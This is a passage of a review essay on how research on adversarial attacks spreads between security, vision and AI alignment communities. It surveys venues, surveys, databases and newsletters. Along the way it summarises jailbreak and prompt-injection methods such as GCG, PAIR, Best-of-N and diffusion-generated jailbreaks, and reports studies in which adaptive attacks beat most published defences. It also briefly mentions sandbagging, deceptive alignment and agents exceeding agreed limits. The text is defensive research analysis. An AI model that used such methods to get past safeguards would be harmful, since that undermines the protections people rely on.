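where *s* is the classifier's score for a class. Repeating the test with larger limits gives a curve of accuracy against attack strength. A classifier that does best on unaltered inputs may do worst as the limit rises, which a test at one setting can miss. Carlini and Wagner used similar high-confidence attacks to break several defences that had looked strong against minimal changes.

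The late connection therefore probably did harm beyond misplaced credit, but it is hard to say how much. Biggio and Roli have an interest in establishing that their own work came first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) agree in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that research on small changes had mostly developed without close connections to earlier security work. They cite Biggio and Roli for this, but their co-author Ian Goodfellow had also worked on Szegedy's paper, so he was acknowledging a shortcoming in his own line of research. Szegedy's result also attracted far more people to the subject, and some repeated work is likely in any field that grows so fast.

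### Adaptive evaluation, learned on images and neglected on text

The PDF case had already shown why defences need adaptive evaluation, but vision researchers relearned this through a long series of failures. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and bypassed seven. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that this study and two earlier ones had shown to be weaker than reported.

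Seven years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues write that the lessons from work on images "seem to have been overlooked". Designers of language-model defences often tested them on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a standard attack without adjusting it to the defence.

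#### Did researchers forget the lesson, or could they not afford it?

Nasr and colleagues also give a more practical explanation. A simple program can find nearly all the weaknesses of an image classifier with little computation, and does so better than any person. Automated attacks on text are slow, need careful tuning and often do worse than skilled people. One such attack, GCG, queries the target model 256,000 times with its original settings to produce one short attack text. Nasr's team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the contestants together beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Few academic teams could organise such a contest for each new defence.

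Carlini had described the same difficulty to alignment researchers in an earlier talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Carlini could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but doubted that anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

The authorship of the 12 defences supports the practical explanation. David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2018 study, also co-wrote StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two of the defences that Nasr's team broke. Chawin Sitawarin worked on StruQ and then on the study that broke it. Both knew about adaptive evaluation, so the problem in their case can't have been that the finding never reached them.

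However, researchers also neglected strong tests that took few resources to run, so the resources required don't fully explain the neglect. In the same talk, Carlini showed how an image defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy failed. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures and appeared to do even better under attack, which its designers should have recognised as a sign that the test was faulty. After Carlini changed one character in the test code, accuracy fell to 5%. People who propose a defence have little incentive to break it, which would apply to both images and text.

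Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give another reason why the method did not carry over from images to language models. In a test with images, the attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, and there is a clear limit on the attacker. With language models, researchers have to decide what counts as harmful, often by asking another model, and attackers can write whatever they like. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a team may be unable to repeat its own test. Researchers who know the lesson from images could therefore still have no agreed way to apply it.

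Some of the harm probably reached users. One of the 12 defences was Model Armor, a Google product, and attacks got past it more than 90% of the time. Customers who relied on weaker tests of such products would have had too much confidence in them. Nasr and colleagues don't report that anyone was attacked as a result. They chose the defences to cover a range of techniques and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results don't measure how often defences fail in general. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

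Their simplest recommendations are that designers spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand and release it in a form that others can easily attack. Neither step needs a new method, and the cost of computing is not a good reason to skip either.

### Preparing for the wrong attacker

Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection to research on adversarial examples. They reviewed more than fifty papers on defences, and nearly all assumed the same attacker, who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Many of the papers cited the need for security to justify this assumption. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would face such a limit, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit.

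| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody could notice | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
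| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The usual example of an attack with small changes is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which had held up against many attacks within the usual limits. Its accuracy was 0% against an attacker who could alter the background freely.

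Some defences caused models to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. An attacker who can keep submitting unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong would prefer the defended model.

Gilmer and colleagues largely exempt earlier security research from this criticism, citing work on spam, malware and network intrusion, where researchers had real attackers to study. They praise a spam filter designed to resist misspellings that spammers were already using. Closer contact with that research might have led vision researchers to more realistic assumptions. The small-change rule spread easily because it gave everyone a simple score to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended it as a toy problem whose solution might apply more widely, but the best solutions did not work against other kinds of attack.

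#### Replies to the criticism

Goodfellow disagreed with parts of the paper he had co-written. He thought research on small changes could still be useful basic science with later benefits for security. He also argued that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them on other models.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Carlini and Goodfellow wrote with several others, gives reasons to study defences even where no realistic attacker exists. One is that small changes to an input expose a large gap between people and machines, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Carlini gave alignment researchers another reason in the talk. If someone trying to make a model fail in a particular way can't do it, the model is unlikely to fail that way by chance. On this argument, an attacker is useful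 for finding the worst case, whether or not the attacker is realistic.

Researchers still disagree about how often academic attacks resemble real ones. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Biggio's 2025 keynote *Wild Patterns*, which shares its title with the earlier survey, describes an academic attack on malware detectors that needed no gradients and also got past some commercial antivirus products. These sources suggest that academic methods can work on real products, but not that criminals are using them.

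Language-model research has since moved towards realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues argue that when researchers gave up the artificial limits, they also lost the ability to measure progress. They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. Vague definitions are acceptable in a paper that exposes a security problem if the danger is clear, but a paper meant to advance understanding should study a narrow, measurable problem.

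That recommendation would also help people outside the field decide what to read. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but one response was "This [adversarial ML] looks futuristic". If developers dismissed the whole subject because of its least realistic papers, they may have missed useful ones. The survey doesn't show how many developers dismissed it for that reason.

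### Most new jailbreak papers may not be worth spreading

Javier Rando argued in a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts that jailbreak research had become a contest for slightly higher scores, like the competitions over ImageNet, an image-recognition test. In Rando's view, most new papers exploit a known weakness a little more effectively. A typical paper might report a 5% improvement from another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request, although researchers already know that models are vulnerable to both.

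Rando would accept a jailbreak paper at a main conference if it breaks a defence believed to be robust, reveals a new kind of weakness, or examines a new kind of system, such as an agent or a model that handles several media. Rando would not accept a paper that only shows that a small variation gets past a company's latest patch, because patches are already known to leave the underlying weakness in place.

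Researchers' choice of attacks gives this argument some support. Rando notes that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG, not its slightly improved successors. In 2025 Biggio made a similar complaint that each new paper on attacking image classifiers claims to outperform all the others. Biggio's team responded with AttackBench, which compares more than 100 attack implementations under the same conditions. If a later attack is hardly better than GCG, an alignment researcher who has read only the GCG paper has lost very little.

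Rando records three replies from colleagues:

- **Researchers are poor judges of their own work.** Everyone tends to think that their paper is the exception, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees, but thinks that such posts still encourage people to reflect.
- **Incremental papers have value.** They bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would prefer people to work on more promising problems where possible.
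- **The field may be making progress.** Rando accepts that systems have become harder to attack in practice, but attributes most of this to complex, closed products that outsiders can't examine properly. Every system has still failed under some attack.

The strongest objection to filtering by novelty is that a small improvement can teach researchers nothing new and still matter to a developer, if it makes an attack easy enough for many more people to use. Conference reviewers and product teams may therefore have good reason to judge the same paper differently.

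### Managing the risk without a robust model

Even an important attack may not require a developer to build a more robust model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies can deal with many attacks more cheaply in other ways. For example, a company can sign its training data cryptographically to reduce the risk of poisoning.

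Their calculation compares an ordinary model with a robust one. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on anything else. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, the two models are equally good when

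*z* = *pA*

Suppose a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. A robust model would be worth using instead only if it were at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, which means at least 94.05% accurate.

The result changes greatly when attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much, their general formula becomes

*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

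| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary mistake | Lowest acceptable accuracy of the robust model |
|---|---|
| 1 time | 94.1% |
| 10 times | 86.3% |
| 100 times | 47.3% |

A shop that recommends the wrong shoes would be near the first row of the table, while a bank that approves a fraudulent loan could be much further down. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude in such cases. They also point out that training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing, which the table leaves out. Nasr's team found failures that make it seem optimistic to assume a robust model resists nearly every attack.

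This is an argument for ignoring many defence papers, but not attacks, because a company can't estimate *p* or *k* without knowing which attacks exist and what they could do to its product. Most companies may need only a short, reliable summary of the research on attacks.

Developers of agents that use language models can limit the actions a manipulated model can take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of one such defence, Progent, which works outside the model. The attack succeeded 4.2% of the time before it was adapted to the defence and 2.6% afterwards. With only three runs, the difference between these rates means little, but both are far below the rates of over 90% that Nasr's team reached against most defences. The comparison is rough because the models and attacks differed. The test also suggests that some designers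 of new defences have taken up adaptive evaluation.

Rando and colleagues worry that relying on surrounding safeguards makes systems harder to examine. A company that hides how its defences work may protect users today while preventing outside researchers from discovering that those defences are weak.

### Specialists, and readers nobody wanted

Selective reading also lets people specialise. An interpretability researcher who tried to follow every new jailbreak would have little time for interpretability. Separate groups can also approach a problem from different directions. Biggio's team asked how an attacker would evade a filter, and Szegedy's asked what a network had learned. Their independent discoveries confirmed each other, and Szegedy's drew attention to how small a change could fool a network. Nobody seems to have measured whether such benefits outweigh the effort spent on repeated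 work.

Alignment researchers have a particular reason not to filter out attack research altogether. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all current machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack and that this causes serious problems for existing alignment proposals. Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that they can solve only by solving adversarial examples first. To follow that advice, they need to understand the general weakness, but not every attack that exploits it.

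Wider spread can also help attackers. For *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), Albert, Delano and colleagues read the social impact statements in 88 NeurIPS 2020 papers about attacks and defences. The most common negative effect was on security, which appeared in 23 statements, usually because someone might misuse a published attack. Another 43 statements included no negative effects.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their methods, but argue that keeping them private would be more dangerous because developers would continue to rely on defences that don't work. This argument is persuasive for a general result about weak testing, particularly as skilled people were already breaking these systems by hand, but less so for ready-made attack texts or the harmful answers that some benchmark makers have left in public repositories. Defenders can often learn enough from a description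 of the weakness and the attack's success rate, and get the remaining details on request.

Work by Albert and colleagues suggests that spread to developers is not always good. In 62 of the 88 statements, researchers treated robustness as desirable whatever the system was for. But people can use attacks to protect themselves, for example by altering their photographs so that facial recognition fails. If the developer of a surveillance system learns of that attack and blocks it, the people who relied on it lose that protection.

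### Telling a harmful stall from a sensible filter

A low citation count does not show whether researchers missed an important paper or sensibly ignored a minor one. The best evidence of harm is a later mistake that the finding would have prevented, so an unread paper that would have changed nobody's decision does not count. Defensive distillation is probably an example of such a mistake, since its designers could have tried an idea that was already in print.

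The loss also depends on whether readers could have learned the same thing elsewhere. Alignment researchers who missed the white-box image jailbreak from ACM Multimedia could get its main point from earlier papers. What a new role-play jailbreak shows can usually be learned elsewhere too. But a finding that a trusted defence doesn't work has few substitutes, because people will go on using the defence until they hear about it.

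The loss depends partly on whether the attacker is plausible for the system in question. A developer whose customers never see the model's internal values can give less weight to attacks that require them, unless attacks developed on other models also work on its own. An alignment researcher looking for the worst case has less reason to discount those attacks. A finding's failure to spread can therefore be reasonable in one community and harmful in another.

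When people know about a finding but don't act on it, their explanation can show whether they considered it and what would help. Google's explanation for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty is open to criticism, but it shows that the company considered them. If the reason is a lack of resources, as it partly was for adaptive tests on text, more publicity will do little, and researchers need shared testing or tools that use fewer resources.

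These checks work better in hindsight. Without Nasr's team, which had the staff and computing power to attack 12 defences, most of those near-zero success rates might still be accepted, and nobody would know that a lesson had not been learned. There are therefore probably more cases of harm than the known ones. A sensible filter can also become harmful when the technology changes. Biggio notes that language models have given attackers far more opportunities and that companies are now deploying agents. A developer who had good reason to ignore an attack on a chatbot in 2023 should reconsider it before letting the same kind of model send email or spend money.

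## Which venues, surveys and databases connect the communities?

Conferences, surveys, databases and newsletters can all bring attack findings to people who don't read the venues where those findings first appear. A good connector draws on several families of venues, reaches alignment researchers or developers, and keeps up with new work, but few do all three. It is also much easier to show that people use a connector than to show that it led someone to learn or do something they otherwise wouldn't have. Most attack papers circulate as preprints, so readers may have found them without any help.

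### Conferences and workshops that mix fields

Three venues deliberately bring different fields together. AISec, a workshop on AI and security held alongside ACM CCS, first ran in 2008, according to the bibliography dblp. SaTML, the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, began in 2023. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in 2025.

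| Venue | First edition | Latest edition | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISec | October 2008, Alexandria, Virginia | 15 November 2026, The Hague | 39 papers |
| SaTML | 2023 | 23–25 March 2026, Munich | 112 papers from 2023 to 2025 in Roytburg and Miller's filtered collection |
| IASEAI | 6–7 February 2025, Paris | 24–26 February 2026, Paris | More than 800 researchers; 58 items in the proceedings |

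#### AISec

AISec's call for papers covers the widest range of subjects. The *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) invites work on spam, malware and adversarial machine learning, as well as deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its trainers' goals) and sandbagging (when a model deliberately does badly on a test). The time between submission and presentation is also shorter than at the main conference. Papers for the mid-November workshop were due by 24 July, while the main conference's last deadline was in April.

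AISec's list of reviewers is better evidence of who takes part than its call for papers, which shows whom the organisers would like to attract. Of about 140 reviewers for 2026, 14 list Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or Google DeepMind as an employer, including eight who list Microsoft. Reviewers read papers before publication, so staff at some developers see new findings early through AISec. No reviewer lists Anthropic, OpenAI or an organisation that specialises in alignment.

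Alignment researchers may still submit papers or read the proceedings. A runner-up for the 2026 paper awards, by staff of the security company Dreadnode, examined whether agents stay within agreed limits when their goal gives them a reason to exceed those limits, a question close to alignment.

In 2023 AISec also published a very influential paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues. It introduced indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the hostile instructions come from a source such as a web page or an email. The paper had already been public as a preprint for about nine months, so the workshop probably improved its reputation more than it widened its readership.

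#### SaTML

IEEE's call for papers for SaTML 2026 covers attacks, defences, privacy, fairness and the use of secure machine learning in practice. According to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), the programme chairs were Konrad Rieck, who leads a group on machine learning and security, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University. Rieck also reviews for AISec, which covers similar subjects.

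SaTML publishes systematization papers too. Oakland SoK's *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists a 2026 paper on hidden triggers in face-recognition systems, which would also interest vision researchers. Matthew Jagielski, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote another listed paper, about using less personal data in machine learning, so SaTML has at least one direct link to a leading developer.

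SaTML published the PAIR jailbreak in 2025, about a year after JailbreakBench began distributing PAIR's results. Like Greshake's paper, PAIR had spread before the conference accepted it.

PAIR would have spread without SaTML, so a contest that the conference hosted in 2024 is better evidence that it connects the communities. Teams built defences to stop language models revealing a secret, and other teams tried to break them. The contest produced a dataset that would not otherwise exist, which the organisers, from universities and Microsoft, published at NeurIPS.

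#### IASEAI

The first IASEAI conference was free but invitation-only, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. ICT4Peace, which took part, describes an audience from universities, industry, government and civil society. A year later, more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). DFKI, a German AI research centre, co-organised a workshop there to strengthen collaboration between disciplines.

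IASEAI mainly connects alignment with ethics. Roytburg and Miller published their network study in its proceedings and described its community as standing between safety, ethics and alignment, without mentioning security or vision. The 58 items in the proceedings include a study of privacy in language models and a study of the tasks people would like robots to do. Some items may present attacks, but nobody has published a count. The proceedings came out in July, more than four months after the conference.

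#### Safety workshops at the large conferences

The NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop provides the clearest example of a finding spreading from a venue. Perez and Ribeiro presented a prompt-injection study there, and both the AgentDojo team and researchers at OpenAI later drew on it. But the study was also available as a preprint, so both groups may have found it without the workshop.

Workshops of this kind have to win a place at the host conference each year, and many run only once or twice, so AISec's 19 editions are unusual.

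### Joint papers and fellowships

When company employees and university researchers write a paper together, the company can learn of a finding before it is published. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked with university researchers on *The Attacker Moves Second*, which broke 12 published defences. Those employees therefore knew before publication that the defences failed, but it is unknown whether they told the colleagues who build products.

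Relatively few papers connect the communities. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics research. No equivalent figure exists for alignment and security.

Fellowships are designed to produce joint papers. MATS, which began in 2021, places people who want to work on AI safety with experienced mentors for several months. The mentors come from companies, nonprofits and universities, so a fellow often writes papers with people from more than one of these groups.

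Other research groups have reused Best-of-N jailbreaking, which a team from MATS, Anthropic and several universities published in December 2024. The method automatically tries many slightly varied versions of a request, and it works on text, images and sound. Security researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University included it in a 2026 comparison of 13 attacks. On a new set of requests, it succeeded between 6% and 48% of the time, depending on the model. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich also compared an attack of their own with it.

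Two teams outside alignment research therefore used the paper. Their use doesn't show that the fellowship was responsible, since a paper with Anthropic employees among its authors would have found readers anyway. The people MATS selects as fellows may also be more likely than others to work across fields. Fellowships can account for only part of the contact between communities, since most conference papers on safety have no known tie to a specialist organisation or programme.

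### Two surveys of attacks on language models

A survey can save an outsider from reading hundreds of papers. Two recent ones cover jailbreaks in detail, and both titles begin with "SoK", short for "systematization of knowledge". Hanbin Hong and colleagues, mostly at the University of Connecticut, first posted their *SoK* on prompt security in October 2025. It covers 272 studies, and they last updated the collection in May 2026. Feiyue Xu and colleagues, all at Shanghai Jiao Tong University except one at Microsoft, published their *SoK* on jailbreak robustness at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

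#### Where their references come from

The table shows a hand count of the two surveys' reference lists. It includes works on attacks, defences and ways of testing them, sorted by the venue given in each list. It leaves out model documentation, ordinary capability tests and general training data.

| Family of venue | Hong and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI | 61 (29%) | 25 (29%) |
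| Language processing | 47 (22%) | 13 (15%) |
| Security | 25 (12%) | 6 (7%) |
| Multimedia and signal processing | 3 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Computer vision | 2 (1%) | 0 |
| Other | 16 (8%) | 5 (6%) |
| Preprint only | 56 (27%) | 36 (42%) |
| Total | 210 | 86 |

Security researchers wrote both surveys, which draw on several kinds of venues but mainly on machine-learning and language conferences. The share of security papers was higher, at 24%, in the surveys that Zhang examined, but those surveys covered all of AI security and privacy.

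The two lists include almost no multimedia research. Their only reference from ACM Multimedia is a 2024 paper on automated attacks against vision-language models. Neither list includes the paper on a white-box image jailbreak published at the same conference that year.

The venues that mix fields also contribute very few papers. Each list has one paper from SaTML, PAIR. Hong's list has one paper from AISec and Xu's has none. Neither list has a paper from IASEAI, which is much younger. Only six of Hong's 210 references name a workshop, but this count understates the role of workshops, because authors often present early work at one and later publish it at a conference, and people then cite the conference version.

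The count has several limits:

- **Scope.** Both surveys concentrate on attacks made with text. A low share of vision and multimedia papers is therefore what one would expect, and it isn't evidence that the authors overlooked them.
- **Baseline.** Nobody knows how many relevant papers each family of venues published, so the table can't show which families the surveys neglect.
- **Preprints.** Surveys often cite the preprint of a paper that a conference later accepted. At least six of the 36 works that Xu's team cite as preprints have a published version in Hong's list.
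- **Sorting.** There was no second, independent count, and some venues fit two families. Four of Hong's references come from the Conference on Language Modeling, which the table places under machine learning. Moving them would make the first two rows 57 and 51.

About 48 of Xu's 86 works appear among Hong's 210 when matched by title, so someone who relied on the longer list would miss roughly four in ten of the works in the shorter one. The true gap may be smaller, because Hong's team reviewed more studies than their reference list contains.

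#### Who reads them

Findings from alignment-focused groups reach these surveys. Hong and colleagues cite the StrongREJECT benchmark and Tensor Trust, an online prompt-injection game, both of which involved members of an alignment research group at Berkeley. They also cite HarmBench, from the Center for AI Safety, and a FAR.AI study of how robustness changes as models grow.

In the other direction, we found no comparable evidence that alignment researchers or developers have used either survey, apart from the Microsoft employee who helped write Xu's. Both surveys are recent, so citations may still come.

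#### What a reader can take from them

Xu and colleagues list 34 jailbreak methods and record whether each has public code (28 do), what access it needs, and how much computing or use of other models it requires. An alignment researcher looking for an attack that needs few resources and works through a chat interface could choose one from this table in a few minutes.

Hong's team also released the 445,752 jailbreak prompts they had gathered from 48 sources, along with more than a million harmless ones. Releasing them makes old attacks easier to reuse, but it raises the same concern about misuse as the harmful answers in benchmark repositories.

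Success rates are much less safe to copy from a survey, because they can depend heavily on how answers are scored. In one test, Hong's team scored the same 97 answers from a model under attack in three ways. HarmBench's judge counted 92.8% as successful attacks when given the attack text, but only 6.2% when given the original harmful request instead. A third method, which used only the answers, counted 43.3%.

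Neither survey solves the problem of staying current. Hong's team have already updated theirs once and maintain a public leaderboard. Xu's team call for an open repository of attacks, defences and test procedures that many organisations would update together, which suggests they don't think an adequate one exists.

### International reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a much clearer route to developers, because representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies reviewed a draft. More than 100 experts gave guidance on the report, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

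Some of its writers have first-hand experience of attack research. Maksym Andriushchenko, who led one chapter, helped create JailbreakBench and is first author of the paper on one of the 13 attacks that Xu's team tested. Stephen Casper, another writer, works on technical safety research. A developer's policy staff might never read either researcher's papers but could learn their conclusions from the report.

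The report is written for policymakers and covers topics from biological weapons to jobs, so it gives individual attacks little space. Its section on technical safeguards and monitoring, about 12 pages long, describes how well safeguards hold up in general, but a reader who wants to test a model against a particular attack would need the original papers. The report comes out about once a year, with shorter updates in between.

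*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* is more technical. It grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, along with people from FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety, MATS and several government institutes. A companion report on agents lists resistance to attack among its ten principles and draws on practices that developers described.

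Few other documents bring developers and alignment researchers together on this scale. But the two reports involved many of the same people. Yoshua Bengio chaired one and sat on the steering committee of the other, and Casper, Stephen Clare, Ben Bucknall, Malcolm Murray and Stuart Russell contributed to both. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than agreement between two independent groups would be.

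Taking part in a review is good evidence that someone at a company received the findings, but not that the company changed a test or a product. Neither report traces such a change to an attack paper. The Singapore AI Safety Institute argues that lack of knowledge is often not the problem, because existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. On this view, developers need stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods. If so, circulating attack findings more widely would help less than its supporters hope.

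### Databases, reading lists and newsletters

Databases and lists can be kept current more easily than a yearly report, but each has its own rule for what to include, so their gaps differ.

| Resource | How an entry gets in | Size | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Journalists, users and researchers submit events, and editors review each one | 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024 | Attacks shown only in research, and incidents nobody made public |
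| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE and outside contributors describe techniques from real attacks or security tests | A matrix of techniques with case studies | Differences between similar attacks, and most misalignment without an attacker |
| Language Model Security Database | New papers join a queue, and a person approves each entry | 985 findings in September 2026 | Papers still in the queue, and attacks on other kinds of model |
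| Continuation of Carlini's list | A program scores new preprints | 2,806 papers from September 2025 to August 2026 | Papers never posted on arXiv, and topics with new vocabulary |
| Curated GitHub lists | Volunteers add papers | Varies | Whatever the volunteers overlook or have no time for |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Editors choose a few papers | Three research summaries in issue 18 | Nearly everything else |

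#### Incidents and techniques

The AI Incident Database covered prompt injection once the attack affected a public product, the Twitter bot that users hijacked in September 2022. An attack that exists only in a conference paper doesn't qualify as an incident, so the database is better for showing which findings have mattered in practice than for warning developers about new ones.

AI security researchers use it, for example in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the study of AI vendors' policies. But their use of it doesn't show that a developer prevented anything by reading an entry.

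MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, developed ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, from a project it published with Microsoft and other companies in 2020. ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, so a company's security team can read it without learning new terms. In 2025 MITRE added techniques for attacks on AI agents. ATLAS is better at spreading findings to developers' security staff than to alignment researchers, who seldom use such catalogues. Evidence that an ATLAS entry led a company to fix a model is hard to find.

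#### A company's database of papers

The testing company Promptfoo maintains the *Language Model Security Database*, which includes 1,119 tested models. Each entry summarises one piece of public research and lists the models that the researchers tested, so a developer can search for its own model by name.

The list covers some subjects that get little attention in other venues, surveys and databases. Of the ten entries at the top in September 2026, three describe attacks on models that process speech or other sound, and one describes hiding instructions inside an image. Another shows how altered inputs can mislead sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a model. Alignment researchers who rely on that tool have a reason to read it.

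All ten entries came from arXiv, however, so work that appeared only in conference proceedings may be harder to find in the database. The summaries repeat the success rates that researchers reported, generally without independent checks. Promptfoo also warns that a recent analysis date doesn't mean the database covers all recent research. The database has 985 findings, about one for every 50 safety papers that Chu's team counted in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, though many of those papers present no attack.

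There are no figures on who uses the database. Its maker sells testing tools, so findings could reach companies' tests through them, but it is unclear whether entries regularly become tests.

#### What happened when Carlini's list became automatic

Nicholas Carlini for years kept a list of preprints on adversarial examples, which grew to 13,697 entries. Waseda University now hosts an automated continuation that starts in mid-September 2025. The program behind it learned from the original entries which words are typical of such papers, and it uses them to score each new preprint. It lists those that score at least 40%.

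In a test on papers it had not seen, the program scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It almost always ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one that wasn't on it. However, the test used older papers, and the subject is changing, so the program may do less well on new ones.

In the entries for August 2026, papers on classic attacks against image models score as high as 99%. Three papers on instructions hidden in material that agents or robots read score only 59%, while a paper on using machine learning to detect SQL injection scores 73%. A program trained on Carlini's past choices may therefore score papers too low when they cover the attacks that now matter most to people who build agents, and some of those papers may fall below the threshold.

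Readers also have to pick out the relevant papers from the list themselves, and it added about 240 papers a month. The list is useful for searching the whole literature, but an alignment researcher looking for the two or three papers that matter would still need a guide.

#### Reading lists that shape research

Volunteers maintain many reading lists on GitHub, and the lists' influence on research is easier to document than that of the larger databases. The study of AI vendors took its security papers from one such list, Chu's team found their comparison papers through several, and Hong's team used curated security bibliographies to build their collection.

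The lists affect what researchers see, since each of these studies would have looked different without them. If a volunteer leaves out multimedia papers, so will a study that draws on the list, and its readers may conclude that multimedia researchers have little to say about attacks. A list also depends on its owner's spare time, and readers can judge whether an old list is complete or abandoned only by the date of its last change.

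#### A newsletter for people who work on safety

The ML Safety Newsletter goes to people interested in alignment. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, started it in 2021. Issue 18, *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, covers a jailbreak paper from the Technical University of Munich alongside two pieces of alignment research.

The Munich researchers generated jailbreaks with a diffusion language model, which fills gaps in a text instead of always predicting the next word. The attacks succeeded on 53% of harmful requests to GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method, Best-of-N. The newsletter explains this in about a page and draws out two implications for alignment researchers, which security papers seldom do. Attackers can use the method with an open model and little computing power, and developers could use it to train their filters.

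Like any digest, the newsletter has limited coverage. It has published eighteen issues since 2021, about four a year, so at three papers per issue it would cover about a dozen papers a year. The editors publish no selection rule, so nothing can be inferred from a paper's absence. There is no public record of a reader taking up an attack after seeing it in the newsletter, but readers rarely cite newsletters even when they learn from them.

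### Papers with Code and the new rule for surveys

Two changes in 2025 removed or restricted ways in which outsiders found research. If they mattered, their effects should be visible by now.

In July 2025 Meta closed Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked the results for each task. A visitor could look up adversarial robustness, for example, and see which methods had scored best and which had public code. Meta redirected visitors to GitHub, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, opened a page of trending papers as a successor. The new page is easy to browse, but a paper's popularity is a poor indicator of whether its defence has survived the strongest attacks.

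The loss was probably smaller for attack research than for some other subjects. RobustBench and JailbreakBench run their own rankings, and a search engine or an AI model can often find a paper's code. People from other fields are the most likely to have lost something, since they may not know these rankings exist. We found no measurement of the effect on attack research, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

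The second change was arXiv's announcement on 31 October 2025 that its computer science section would accept survey and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Review by a workshop would generally not be enough. Moderators had been receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them written largely by AI and little more than annotated bibliographies.

The timing of the two surveys of language-model attacks is consistent with the new rule. Hong's team posted theirs in October 2025, before the announcement. Xu's team posted theirs in May 2026, the month of the conference. The conference's last submission deadline had been the previous November, so under the old practice they could have posted it at least six months earlier. Authors sometimes wait for other reasons, so two papers aren't enough to show that the rule caused the delay.

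If a survey waited six months for publication, nearly 1,500 new preprints on adversarial machine learning would appear in that time, at the rate of the list that continues Carlini's. The survey's authors can add recent work before publication, as Hong's team did, but outsiders don't have the survey until then.

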